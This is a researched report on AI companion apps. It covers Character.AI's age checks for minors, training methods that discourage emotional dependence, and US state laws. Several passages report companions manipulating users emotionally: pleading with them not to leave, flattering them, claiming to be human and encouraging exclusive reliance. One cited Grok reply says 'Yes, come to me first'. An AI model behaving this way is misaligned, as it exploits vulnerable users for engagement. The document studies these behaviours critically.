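PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on 25 November that the company had told users elsewhere, in a support document, that age checks were not yet available to them and they didn't need to do anything. Users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand said on Reddit that they had seen no checks. A 15-year-old in Toronto who had signed up as a 20-year-old would probably have noticed no change that day.

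It is unclear when the checks reached each of the other countries. An undated guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says Character.AI has a minimum age of 16 and no age verification, and is still "working to" end open-ended chat for under-18s. This suggests the Welsh government did not consider the removal complete when it wrote the guide, but it doesn't show how long the delay lasted.

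### How Character.AI checks a user's age

The new system keeps the date of birth that users enter and adds three checks.

1. **Stated age.** A user who gives an age under 18 goes straight to the restricted version.
2. **Prediction from behaviour.** A model built by Character.AI estimates whether each remaining user is under 18. techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of a report by The Verge, says that it considers the types of character a user talks to, along with other data from the site and from third parties. Futurism reports that the tool analyses users' chats and connected accounts. Users whom the model takes for adults don't have to do anything.
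3. **A selfie.** The app moves a user who seems to be under 18 to the restricted version at once. An adult can dispute this by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside company that verifies ages and identities.
4. **An identity document.** If the selfie doesn't settle the matter, Persona asks for an official document. Character.AI says it never sees these documents.

Persona recommends this kind of layering in its guide *Verifying Age*. A company starts with information it already has and asks for something more intrusive only if that leaves doubt. Most adults never have to show their face, which makes the system cheaper to run and less annoying to use.

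Everything after the first step depends on the prediction, so a minor whom the model takes for an adult never reaches the selfie step. The model also has to estimate age from tastes that overlap a good deal between age groups. For example, a 35-year-old may spend every evening chatting with anime heroes, and a 16-year-old may practise job interviews with a fictional manager.

New accounts are probably the hardest to judge. A teenager who opens one with a false date of birth has no chat history, so the model has little evidence of her age until she has chatted for a while. Dependent users who return every night provide far more. The checks may therefore work best on the heaviest users, who also have the most reason to evade them.

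### How many users the checks get wrong

Character.AI does not appear to have published error rates for its age model. Discord, a messaging service that also predicts ages, says only that it puts a "small percent" of accounts in the wrong age group, so the rates in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors. The model detects 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults.

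| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90 | 10 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 |

The model catches 90 minors and misses 10, but it also challenges 45 adults. The share of flagged users who really are minors is

90 / (90 + 45) ≈ 67%,

so one challenge in three goes to an adult. With 20 million users and the same rates, 200,000 minors would keep open-ended chat and 900,000 adults would have to prove their age.

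The assumption that a tenth of users are minors matches the ages users report to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a group of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts by 13 March 2025, more than 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. That is about 9.7%. In the article that techyes copied, Anand also said that fewer than 10% of users reported being under 18.

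The true share is probably higher, because these figures rely on stated ages and the app did little to stop children from lying. The states argue that the company probably classified many minors' data as adults' data. The account figures also don't show how many children were using the app when it removed chat, since some accounts are abandoned and some people have several.

The model's real task is harder than the example suggests. It doesn't need to detect minors who give their true age, so it matters only for accounts with an adult's date of birth. Suppose 40 of 1,000 such accounts belong to minors. With the same error rates, the model catches 36 minors and misses 4, but it also wrongly flags 48 adults, so most of the people it flags are adults.

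Some of the minors it catches will get back in. If d is the share of minors the model detects and s is the share of those who then pass the later checks, the share who end up with open-ended chat is

1 − d(1 − s).

With d = 0.9 and s = 0.1, this gives 0.19, so 19 minors in 100 would have access, nearly twice as many as the model missed. A minor might pass because she looks older than she is, or because an older brother takes the selfie in her place.

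Character.AI can catch more minors by flagging users on weaker evidence, but it will also wrongly flag more adults. Those adults lose access to their companions until they prove their age, which may upset someone who talks to one every day. In November 2025, PiunikaWeb reported that some adults could not verify their age with an identity document, and that Character.AI told people placed in the wrong age group to contact its support staff.

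### What happened afterwards

Child safety advocates mostly welcomed the decision but questioned how the company would enforce it, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, told Fortune the decision was a "good first step". But she said Character.AI had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy, and had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off children who had become dependent.

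Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, also warned that the removal could put some young people at risk of self-harm or suicide, and she asked California to issue a public service announcement. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* describes a boy who became despondent when his mother took his phone away. After he died, she came to see his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief.

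Cassie Lawrence, a company spokesperson, told KQED that Character.AI had consulted experts on teenagers' online safety and was ending chat slowly. It had also given teenagers lists of mental health resources and other forums for their age group. Such lists help teenagers who are willing to look for help, but they probably do less for those who have withdrawn from other people and have just lost the character they confided in.

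There is very little evidence about how teenagers reacted. Some probably grieved, judging by the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied. But nobody seems to have measured how the same group of teenagers felt before and after the removal. Such a study could have shown whether the taper helped, and whether those who lost a companion were lonelier a month later or had moved on.

There is more evidence that minors could get around the restriction, but it is not conclusive. *60 Minutes* reported on 7 December 2025 that researchers had logged in with a false age and clicked past a suicide-help message to continue a chat. Kentucky's complaint cites this as proof that children could still get in, but says only that the test took place after Character.AI announced its changes. The researchers may have done it before 25 November, while minors were still allowed to chat. A test by adults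 using a new account also doesn't show whether the prediction model would detect a real teenager after a week of conversations.

ParentsTogether reported that new accounts with an adult's date of birth faced no age check. This is stronger evidence because it describes the system after Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors. In October 2026 the states also told the bankruptcy court that users could circumvent the restriction. It is fairly safe to conclude that a determined teenager could get in by lying about her age, though nobody has established how many did.

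It is also unclear how many minors moved to other apps. The large surveys of teenagers combine companion apps with general chatbots, so they can't detect a move from Character.AI to Chai or Talkie. Anand said that Character.AI's earlier restrictions had already sent some minors to less safe platforms. His claim is plausible because other companion apps are free to download and several had weaker safeguards in 2025, though he had a commercial reason to present his own app as safer. Some Replika users also recreated their companions elsewhere after unwelcome updates.

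### Whether removal was better than improving the filters

The main argument for removing open-ended chat is that even a perfect content filter would miss emotional dependence. Removal ends the conversations that lead to dependence, as long as the app knows the user's age. Removal is also much easier to check than a filter, because a regulator can test whether an account registered to a minor can start an open-ended chat but can't realistically test how hundreds of millions of characters will behave in long conversations.

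Character.AI could have kept a daily time limit instead. A permanent cap of half an hour would have protected sleep and schoolwork while letting teenagers keep a character they liked. It might also have given them less reason to lie about their age. But a teenager can be badly attached to a character she uses for half an hour a day, and the limit could be distressing if the character pleads with her at the end of each session. A trial could have compared a cap with full removal, but Character.AI doesn't appear to have published one.

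Removing open-ended chat is also a loss for teenagers who benefited from it. Some used companions for comfort or to rehearse difficult conversations. A shy 17-year-old, for example, might have practised telling a character that he is gay before telling his parents.

The trials with adults found little lasting benefit, which suggests that removal does fairly little long-term harm to a typical user, though this may not be true for an isolated teenager going through a bad month. The harm also occurs mainly during the transition, because a child who joins in 2027 and only ever uses Stories has no companion to lose.

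Displacement is more worrying, because it can happen within Character.AI. Before the removal, a 15-year-old who gave her real age got the cautious model and stricter filters. If she now opens an account as a 19-year-old to get her characters back, she gets the adult model and her parents get no reports. Removal can therefore leave teenagers who evade it worse off than before, even though it protects those who accept it. Whether it does more good than harm depends partly on how many teenagers do each, so the missing error rates are important.

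A restriction that is easy to evade can still change what most people do, because many teenagers won't bother to evade it, particularly those who were only mildly interested. So the ease of evasion doesn't show that the company should have kept open-ended chat. But age checks are essential to the policy, because without them the removal mainly affects children who give their real age.

The checks also reduce privacy, for adults as well as minors. Kuyda made a similar objection when she defended Replika's lack of identity checks. Character.AI partly addresses it by having Persona handle the selfies and documents. OpenAI, which also uses Persona, says in *Age prediction in ChatGPT* that it receives only a date of birth or an age prediction.

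This arrangement protects documents better than conversations. Character.AI's own model infers users' ages from how they use the app, and the company already stores chats that some users would find more embarrassing to have exposed than a passport. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the states objected in November 2026 that the proposed bankruptcy sale included chat histories from accounts registered to minors, linked to profiles and to risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to flagged users. After the auction in December, the company said that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or data, but that promise may not cover children who registered as adults.

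Jain also criticizes the removal for leaving the product's design unchanged for adults. A user who turns 18 gets access to the same characters that the company judged unsuitable for her as a minor, and some of them may still resist when she says goodbye. An age limit is reasonable where the evidence is uncertain and the users are children, but it does not help dependent adults.

On balance, the removal was a sensible precaution. There is only weak evidence that open-ended chat harms typical teenagers or that they need it, and the company had no reliable way to identify those who were becoming dependent. The case for the removal would be much stronger if the company had published its error rates and followed up with some of the teenagers who lost access.

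### How other services limit teenagers' access

In October 2025 Meta planned controls that would let parents block their children from chatting with AI characters on its apps, either entirely or one character at a time, and see summaries of the topics discussed. Nolan reports that Meta intended to introduce these controls in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia early in 2026. In January 2026 Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready.

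The two approaches differ mainly in what happens when parents do nothing. Meta's original plan let a teenager keep her AI characters unless a parent stepped in, whereas Character.AI's policy takes away open-ended chat even if her parents would allow it. Parental controls let parents treat a mature 17-year-old differently from a vulnerable 13-year-old, but they rely on parents knowing that the characters exist.

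OpenAI restricts ChatGPT for teenagers but still lets them chat with it. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published in August 2026, describes a version with stronger safety protections, features to promote healthy use and more controls for parents. OpenAI automatically moves users to this version if they say they are between 13 and 17, or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Adults moved by mistake can verify their age through Persona.

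There is a reasonable case for treating ChatGPT differently, since teenagers use it for homework and other tasks unrelated to companionship. But some also confide in general chatbots, and a teenager who can no longer talk to her character on Character.AI can take the same troubles to ChatGPT. Her protection there depends on how the model responds when she starts to rely on it.

The states told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's restriction on minors' open-ended chats was voluntary and that the company or a buyer could reverse it at any time. They asked that any buyer restrict these chats and use age checks that don't rely only on stated dates of birth.

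## Training a companion model to discourage dependence

Character.AI's age limit left adults with the same characters as before, including some that object when a user says goodbye. A company can also train its characters to discourage dependence by rewarding replies that maintain boundaries over clingy ones. Developers already use the necessary techniques for other purposes. The harder tasks are deciding which replies encourage dependence and finding out whether users of the retrained model become less dependent.

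### How the training would work

The company first has to define the behaviour it wants, because "don't foster dependence" is too vague to apply consistently. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) gives a usable definition of one bad behaviour, "attachment reinforcement", in which the model presents the user's continued engagement as fulfilling its own emotional needs. "I get so lonely when you're gone" fits this definition, but "I liked hearing about your sister" doesn't. The company also needs to define good behaviours, such as accepting a goodbye or showing interest in the user's friends. Namvarpour and colleagues would add emotional support for users who want to leave a companion for good.

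Next, the company collects pairs of replies to the same message, one better than the other. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had three language models write conversations in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. Another model graded the results, and the researchers kept the best 89%. They continued the longer conversations from both replies at each turn, so their 16,141 pairs include conversations that have already become intimate. A companion company would need such examples, because many of its users have months of affectionate history. But it couldn't just reward the replies in these pairs that avoid a relationship, because they are cold and formal. It would need pairs in which both replies are warm but only one is clingy.

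Clinicians or a language model then label which reply is better, and they often disagree. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) used language models to judge whether a counsellor's reply kept the client's goal in view. Agreement between two judges, corrected for chance, was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.60 when the judges had to quote the words that kept the goal in view. A company could ask labellers to quote the words that press a user to stay.

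The company can train on the labelled pairs directly. In direct preference optimisation, which Chen and colleagues used, training adjusts the model to reduce

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

x is the conversation so far, y⁺ is the better reply and y⁻ is the worse one. π is the probability that the model in training writes a given reply, and π₀ is the probability that the original model writes it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression shrinks as the better reply becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the original model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original, which should help a companion keep the personality its users know.

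Finally, the company tests the new model in long conversations, because messages pleading with the user not to leave may appear only after a month of intimate chat.

### Weighing preference against dependence

A company that wants its companions to be popular as well as safe needs a rule for trading one aim against the other. A simple rule gives each reply r in a conversation x the score

S(r) = P(r | x) − λ · D(r | x).

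P is the preference score, a reward model's estimate of how much people would like the reply. D is the dependence score, a second model's estimate of how strongly the reply encourages exclusive or compulsive reliance. The company chooses λ, the number of preference points it will give up to lower the dependence score by one point. With λ = 0, the rule is ordinary preference training. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly uses separate reward and cost models to balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

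Take a user who types that she has to go to bed. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Reply | P | D | S at λ = 0.1 | S at λ = 0.5 | S at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinging: "Already? I'll be so lonely without you." | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.50 | −3.10 |
| Warm release: "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow!" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Curt: "Goodbye." | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

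The warm release beats the clinging reply when

0.7 − 0.1λ > 0.9 − 0.8λ,

which means λ > 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A very large λ causes a different problem. Above λ = 4, the curt reply wins, because it carries no risk of dependence at all. The company therefore has to set λ high enough to rule out clinging but low enough to keep the companion friendly.

It can then use S to choose among candidate replies, to set the reward in reinforcement learning, or to label the better reply in a training pair.

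The source of P matters as much as the size of λ. If P predicts whether the user will keep chatting, as Chai's reward model did, clinging replies will score well because they keep people chatting. If P comes from people's considered ratings, clinging replies may score badly even without a penalty, since needy replies in the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues increased people's stated intention to quit the app.

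Training the companion model hard against D may also produce replies that encourage dependence in ways D doesn't detect, such as "Go and have fun, but tell me everything the minute you're home."

### A trial of warmer and colder models

Kirk and colleagues tested how a model's manner affects the people who talk to it. They used their pairs to find a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activity, for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. Adding the vector while the model writes makes it friendlier, more personal and more likely to claim feelings, while subtracting it makes the model formal and distant. The researchers could vary the strength smoothly and used five settings from −1 (coldest) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), with 0 as the unaltered model.

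The researchers recruited 2,028 adults, matched to the UK census on age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one of the five settings. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. Of the 1,996 who began the conversations, 1,820 finished.

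The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on 100-point scales.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
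| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Relationship-seeking models increased attachment but did not improve well-being. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but this advantage shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

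The results suggest that training a companion model to discourage dependence can lower attachment without making the average user worse off, at least over a month. Memory had little effect on most measures, which is surprising given how much companion apps promote it, but four weeks may be too short for a shared history to matter.

Attachment and engagement rose from the cold settings to a peak at +0.5, then fell at +1, where the model's behaviour seems to have put people off. Toning down an extremely gushing companion could therefore make users more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.28, not far from the peak.

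In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Developers who collect preferences after a single chat will therefore overestimate how much people like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week's conversations increased by about two points a week across all settings, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the model. Over time, 23% of participants liked the model less but grew sadder when conversations ended, a pattern Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign of dependence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more fitted the pattern. The classification is far from a diagnosis, because it uses only the direction of each person's two trends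 and so counts even tiny changes. Failing to cut down on use, or giving up time with friends, would be much stronger evidence of dependence.

The trial has other limits as a guide for companion apps. Its participants were paid members of the general public who talked for a few minutes a day, and few had chosen to use a companion app. The vector also increased sycophancy, so warmth alone may not explain the effects. Most importantly, the trial compared relationship-seeking models with distant ones and did not test a model trained to be affectionate and still let users leave.

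### OpenAI's training against emotional reliance

The best-documented case outside companion apps is an October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, reviewed them with outside experts, trained the model and measured the results. More than 170 clinicians helped, including by writing ideal replies and rating the model's answers. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment that interferes with a user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

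In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to real people. The model's friendly reply describes its role as "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them" and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. That question might help the user work out why other people seem difficult, but it also prolongs the chat, so a strict labeller could count it against the model.

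| Measure of replies about emotional reliance | Result after the update |
|---|---|
| Undesired replies in real ChatGPT use | About 80% fewer than from the August 2025 version |
| Automated test on over 1,000 difficult conversations | 97% acceptable, up from 50% for the August version |
| Clinicians' ratings (n = 507) | 42% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o, an older model |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* gives the automated scores more precisely, as 0.507 and 0.976, so failures fell by about 95%, a much larger improvement than the clinicians found. The two comparisons use different older models, which makes the gap hard to interpret. But OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model and to track its performance, and replies will probably pass an automated grader that shares the training's definitions more easily than a psychiatrist's review. The clinicians also disagreed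 at times, reaching the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies across OpenAI's mental health topics.

OpenAI had already said in another 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that GPT-5 was meaningfully better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. But the August version failed about half of the October test. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for that test, so the result is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. The company estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

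The figures are good evidence that training can change how a model replies to attached users. OpenAI did not report whether those users then became less attached.

OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. In *EUDAIMONIA*, an outside study, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models from six companies on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. They checked the replies for nine kinds of undesirable behaviour, including flattery, presenting the AI as a replacement for human relationships, and hooks to keep people talking. GPT-6-Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, failed 19.2% of the checks, compared with 27.2% for GPT-5.5, released in April. Only xAI's Grok-4.7 failed fewer, at 13.8%.

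GPT-6-Astra also came second on longer conversations that Huang and colleagues had kept private, failing 24.0% of checks, so its improvement isn't limited to published test questions. But on one check relevant to attachment, when users seemed to treat it as a real person, it failed in 58.9% of cases to make clear that it was an AI. Huang and colleagues' checks are broader than OpenAI's, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into one trend.

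### Tests of boundary-keeping

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) created *INTIMA*, one of the most detailed tests of how models respond to users who treat them as companions. They studied 53 Reddit posts to identify behaviours such as naming the AI or preferring it to people, then used language models to write 368 test messages covering 31 of these behaviours.

Another language model scores each reply on several labels. Four describe behavior that reinforces companionship: agreeing too readily, sounding human, prolonging the conversation, and presenting the AI as better than people. Four others describe behavior that keeps boundaries: directing the user to other people, saying that the model can't replace a professional, saying that it is a program, and declining a human role.

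All four models in the 2025 test reinforced companionship more than they kept boundaries. Presenting the AI as better than people, which is among the most worrying of these behaviours, was the rarest. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026), who present a newer version of *INTIMA*, emphasise that models kept fewer boundaries as users became more vulnerable. They also report that OpenAI's GPT5-mini kept stronger boundaries than its predecessor, and that users called it "colder".

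The developer of a companion app shouldn't adopt all of these labels as training targets. A model that declines every human role can't play a pirate captain or a boyfriend, and a reply can sound human without encouraging dependence. The labels for prolonging conversations and for belittling human companionship are much closer to what the developer needs to penalise.

INTIMA scores a reply to a single message, so it can't show whether a model's boundaries weaken as a conversation becomes more intimate. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies the same labels at every turn as a simulated user discloses more. In *CoMPASS* (2026), Singh, Keavney and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 play four users who became steadily more attached over up to 12 turns. One was a recently widowed retiree looking for something to do. Depending on the condition, the simulated users treated the AI as human, bonded with it,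 depended on it, did all three, or, in the control, did none. This produced 800 conversations with eight general-purpose models.

When users did all three, six of the eight models reinforced the relationship significantly more than in the control condition. The two exceptions were Anthropic's Claude models. In a conversation about dependence, a Grok model's reply included "Yes, come to me first".

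Large and small models from the same company behaved alike, but behaviour varied a lot between companies. Singh and colleagues conclude that post-training probably matters more than size. This is plausible and would mean that companies can change the behaviour. But companies also differ in their training data and other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 rated every reply, and they reached different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The worst model's average score was 7.1 times the best model's in Claude Sonnet 4's ratings, but only 2.4 times in GPT-5.2's. Both judges ranked the models in almost the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores. A company that relied on one judge to set λ could make the penalty far too large or too small.

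Models may need a separate test for child users. In *CAREBench (2026)*, a child-safety benchmark, GPT-5.4 failed 58% of prompts, GPT-5.5 failed 21.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7.0%. Overall, failure rates were highest for prompts about relationships with the AI. GPT-5.5 tended to respond to these prompts by deepening the relationship proposed in the child's message.

### Scoring dependence that builds over weeks

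The dependence score D rates one reply at a time, but dependence is a pattern of use. In the Character.AI and Replika chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, only 9.8% of users' messages contained a behaviour related to overreliance, so a model that scores replies separately will usually score exchanges without any such behaviour.

A company could measure dependence directly by asking users each month whether they have tried and failed to cut down. But if a user receives 1,500 replies in that month, the company has only one answer to use as a training signal for all of them, and it can't easily tell which replies contributed. The user's job or a break-up may also have affected the answer more than anything the companion wrote.

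A more practical option is to give D some information about the user's habits, so that the same reply scores higher for someone who has been trying to cut down. The training pairs could also cover several visits. *ChatThero (2025)* describes such pairs for an addiction-recovery chatbot, chosen at points where a new session had to take account of an earlier one, such as after a relapse.

This approach has a serious risk, because the information that helps a model protect a vulnerable user could also help it exploit her. Williams and colleagues found this when they trained chatbots on simulated users' approval. The company would have to check that the penalty works for its most dependent users, because an average score could hide a failure among them.

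OpenAI has begun using summaries of earlier context to recognise risks that become clear only over time. According to its post on the method, this work is limited to self-harm and harm to others, so it doesn't yet cover dependence.

### Possessive characters

On apps such as Character.AI and Chai, the user or another creator may have asked for the behaviour that the training penalises. *Caught in a Mafia Romance (2026)*, which studies Character.AI roleplay, has a category for character descriptions with controlling or coercive attachment. One of its examples is the "yandere", an anime character type whose love turns obsessive. Cheerfully wishing the user a good night out with friends would be out of character for a yandere.

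Huang and colleagues treat their rules as defaults that an informed adult may override, for instance by asking for roleplay. This respects adults' choices, but on an app where nearly every chat is roleplay, the rules might rarely apply.

A better compromise is to let a character be possessive within the story but not when the user really wants to leave. A mafia boss can lock the gate when the heroine tries to escape his villa, but if the user types that she has work in the morning, the app should let her go without trying to keep her. The company could train on pairs of examples that differ only in whether the goodbye is part of the story or real. The model would sometimes misread a goodbye, since people also leave in character, but a user who gets a farewell by mistake needs to send only one more message to continue the story.

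The training would also have to withstand the character description. Kirk and colleagues had simulated users ask a model to change its manner halfway through a chat. Models given their manner through written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. An app instruction asking every character to respect goodbyes would therefore probably be easy to override. Steering the whole model would hold up better, but it could also make different characters sound alike.

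### Keeping boundaries without turning cold

Training a model to avoid one fault can encourage the opposite one. Chen and colleagues studied motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people change habits such as drinking. When a client argues against change, the counsellor should neither give up on the goal nor argue back. The researchers trained three models on pairs that penalised only one of these faults.

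Penalising argumentative replies made all three models worse at focusing on the client's goal, and made only two more sensitive to the client. Penalising replies that gave up had little effect because the models rarely gave up. A written instruction made replies more sensitive without weakening their focus on the goal, so the two qualities aren't inherently opposed.

Companion models probably start out too indulgent, since Replika affirmed what the user had written in about nine out of ten replies in Juneja and Lomidze's tests. Training against clinging would have much to correct, but it could easily make the companion lecture users. To reduce this risk, the rejected replies should include cold and preachy examples as well as clinging ones.

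Coldness matters most for people in distress. Someone who writes at 2 a.m. that nobody else will listen may take "You should talk to your friends about this" as another rejection. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom (2026)* simulated pupils who consult an AI. A style that redirected them to real life lowered dependence but raised stress, and it made four or five pupils in each class stop using the AI permanently. These pupils were software following the researchers' assumptions, so the numbers are weak evidence about real children. The mechanism is still believable, and Kirk and colleagues saw something similar in people. Among participants who said goodbye to the coldest model at the end of the trial, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other settings.

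But a very warm model isn't safe for these users either. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found that training five models to be warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models gave worse medical advice and endorsed more conspiracy theories, and their reliability fell most when users expressed vulnerability. *CompanionBench* (2026) distinguishes real support from displays of warmth, and models built for roleplay rank near the bottom despite being the most immersive.

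A companion model should probably let the person writing at 2 a.m. talk first, and later ask whether there is anyone they could call tomorrow. Singh and colleagues tried to allow for this by having judges treat ordinary empathy towards a distressed user as neutral. One judge seems to have applied this exception to every kind of behaviour, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two judges. Paying clinicians to label these conversations is therefore worthwhile, even if a model labels the easier ones.

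### What companion companies have published

Chai, Character.AI and Meta have mostly described training their models to increase engagement or avoid unsuitable content. Meta's check for a preachy tone might count against some replies that maintain boundaries.

Replika has come closest, by acknowledging that training on up-votes can make a model too agreeable. The larger model it planned could have the same fault if it learned from the same up-votes. None of these accounts describes a penalty for encouraging dependence or a test of whether training changes made users less dependent.

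A company could run such a test fairly easily by adapting Chai's randomised test of reward models to compare λ = 0 with λ = 0.5. It could include existing users as well as new ones, and ask all of them about sleep, time with friends and failed attempts to cut down. The company would also learn how many users it loses when its characters let people leave.

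## What the law now requires of companion apps

Companies that make companion apps have published no training methods that discourage dependence, but several US states now regulate some of the replies that encourage it. The first state laws required apps to disclose that a companion is an AI and to respond to suicidal messages. Newer laws, which take effect in 2027, also restrict how a companion may treat a minor, including what it may write when the minor wants to leave, but adults get much less protection.

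Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. In October 2026 New York added a second, much stricter law. The table compares five of these laws.

| Law | In force from | Who must get a notice that the companion is an AI | Whom the limits on emotional manipulation protect |
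|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | 5 November 2025 | All users | Nobody |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Known minors, and anyone who might be misled | Nobody |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | All users | Minors |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone who might be misled | Minors |
| New York, second law | 1 January 2027 | No separate notice | Minors, and anyone whose age the company has not checked |

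The laws also differ in which products they cover. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that California and Washington cover chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship, which may include general assistants and tutors. Oregon's narrower definition requires that the product remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue, so a simple roleplay app without memory might not be covered. New York's second law covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation.

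These definitions matter because most people who confide in AI use ChatGPT rather than a companion app. The definitions are also a target for lobbying. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted.

### Disclosure and breaks

The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires companies to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though only once a day is required, and the company must repeat it at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

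California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires a notice that the companion is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. A user who chooses to chat with a vampire character on Character.AI probably wouldn't be misled, so the law probably wouldn't require a notice. But if the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the companion is an AI and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

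Washington requires companion apps to show minors a notice every hour. It also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human. Common Sense Media had found some Character.AI characters making that claim.

Like Character.AI's disclaimers, these notices probably do little about dependence. The break reminders are weak too. California requires them after three hours, but Character.AI was already notifying teenagers after one hour before the law took effect. Gluck also points out that the law does not define a "continuing" interaction or specify how long a pause resets the clock, so a teenager who takes breaks between long sessions might never see a reminder.

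California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law will set time limits on minors' chatbot use and that OpenAI supported it.

### Suicidal messages

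All twelve states require a procedure for detecting suicidal messages and referring users to help, and this duty generally covers adults. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* prohibits companies from offering a companion without such a procedure. Nomi told Australia's regulator that in mid-2025 it did not direct users to support when they mentioned self-harm. An app that still worked that way would now break the law in New York and California.

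California also requires companies to publish their procedures and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users are in danger or if a company lowers its classifier's threshold and detects more of them. The law doesn't require companies to report what share of real crises their systems detect.

Oregon also requires a further response, based on clinical best practice, if someone remains suicidal after seeing the crisis information. Washington requires companies' procedures to cover eating disorders, which Replika handled much worse than active suicidal thoughts in Juneja and Lomidze's tests. SB 1119 will require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An alert could bring help quickly, but some teenagers who know about the alerts may stop confiding in the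 chatbot, and a few may be in danger from the parent who receives one.

### Age checks

SB 243's rules for minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor. A minor who registers as an adult gets none of these protections, and a company that avoids finding out users' ages has fewer duties than one that checks. Oregon's law also applies when a company has "reason to believe" that a user is a minor. Gluck thinks this probably obliges companies to act on cues in a user's behaviour, such as frequent mentions of homework.

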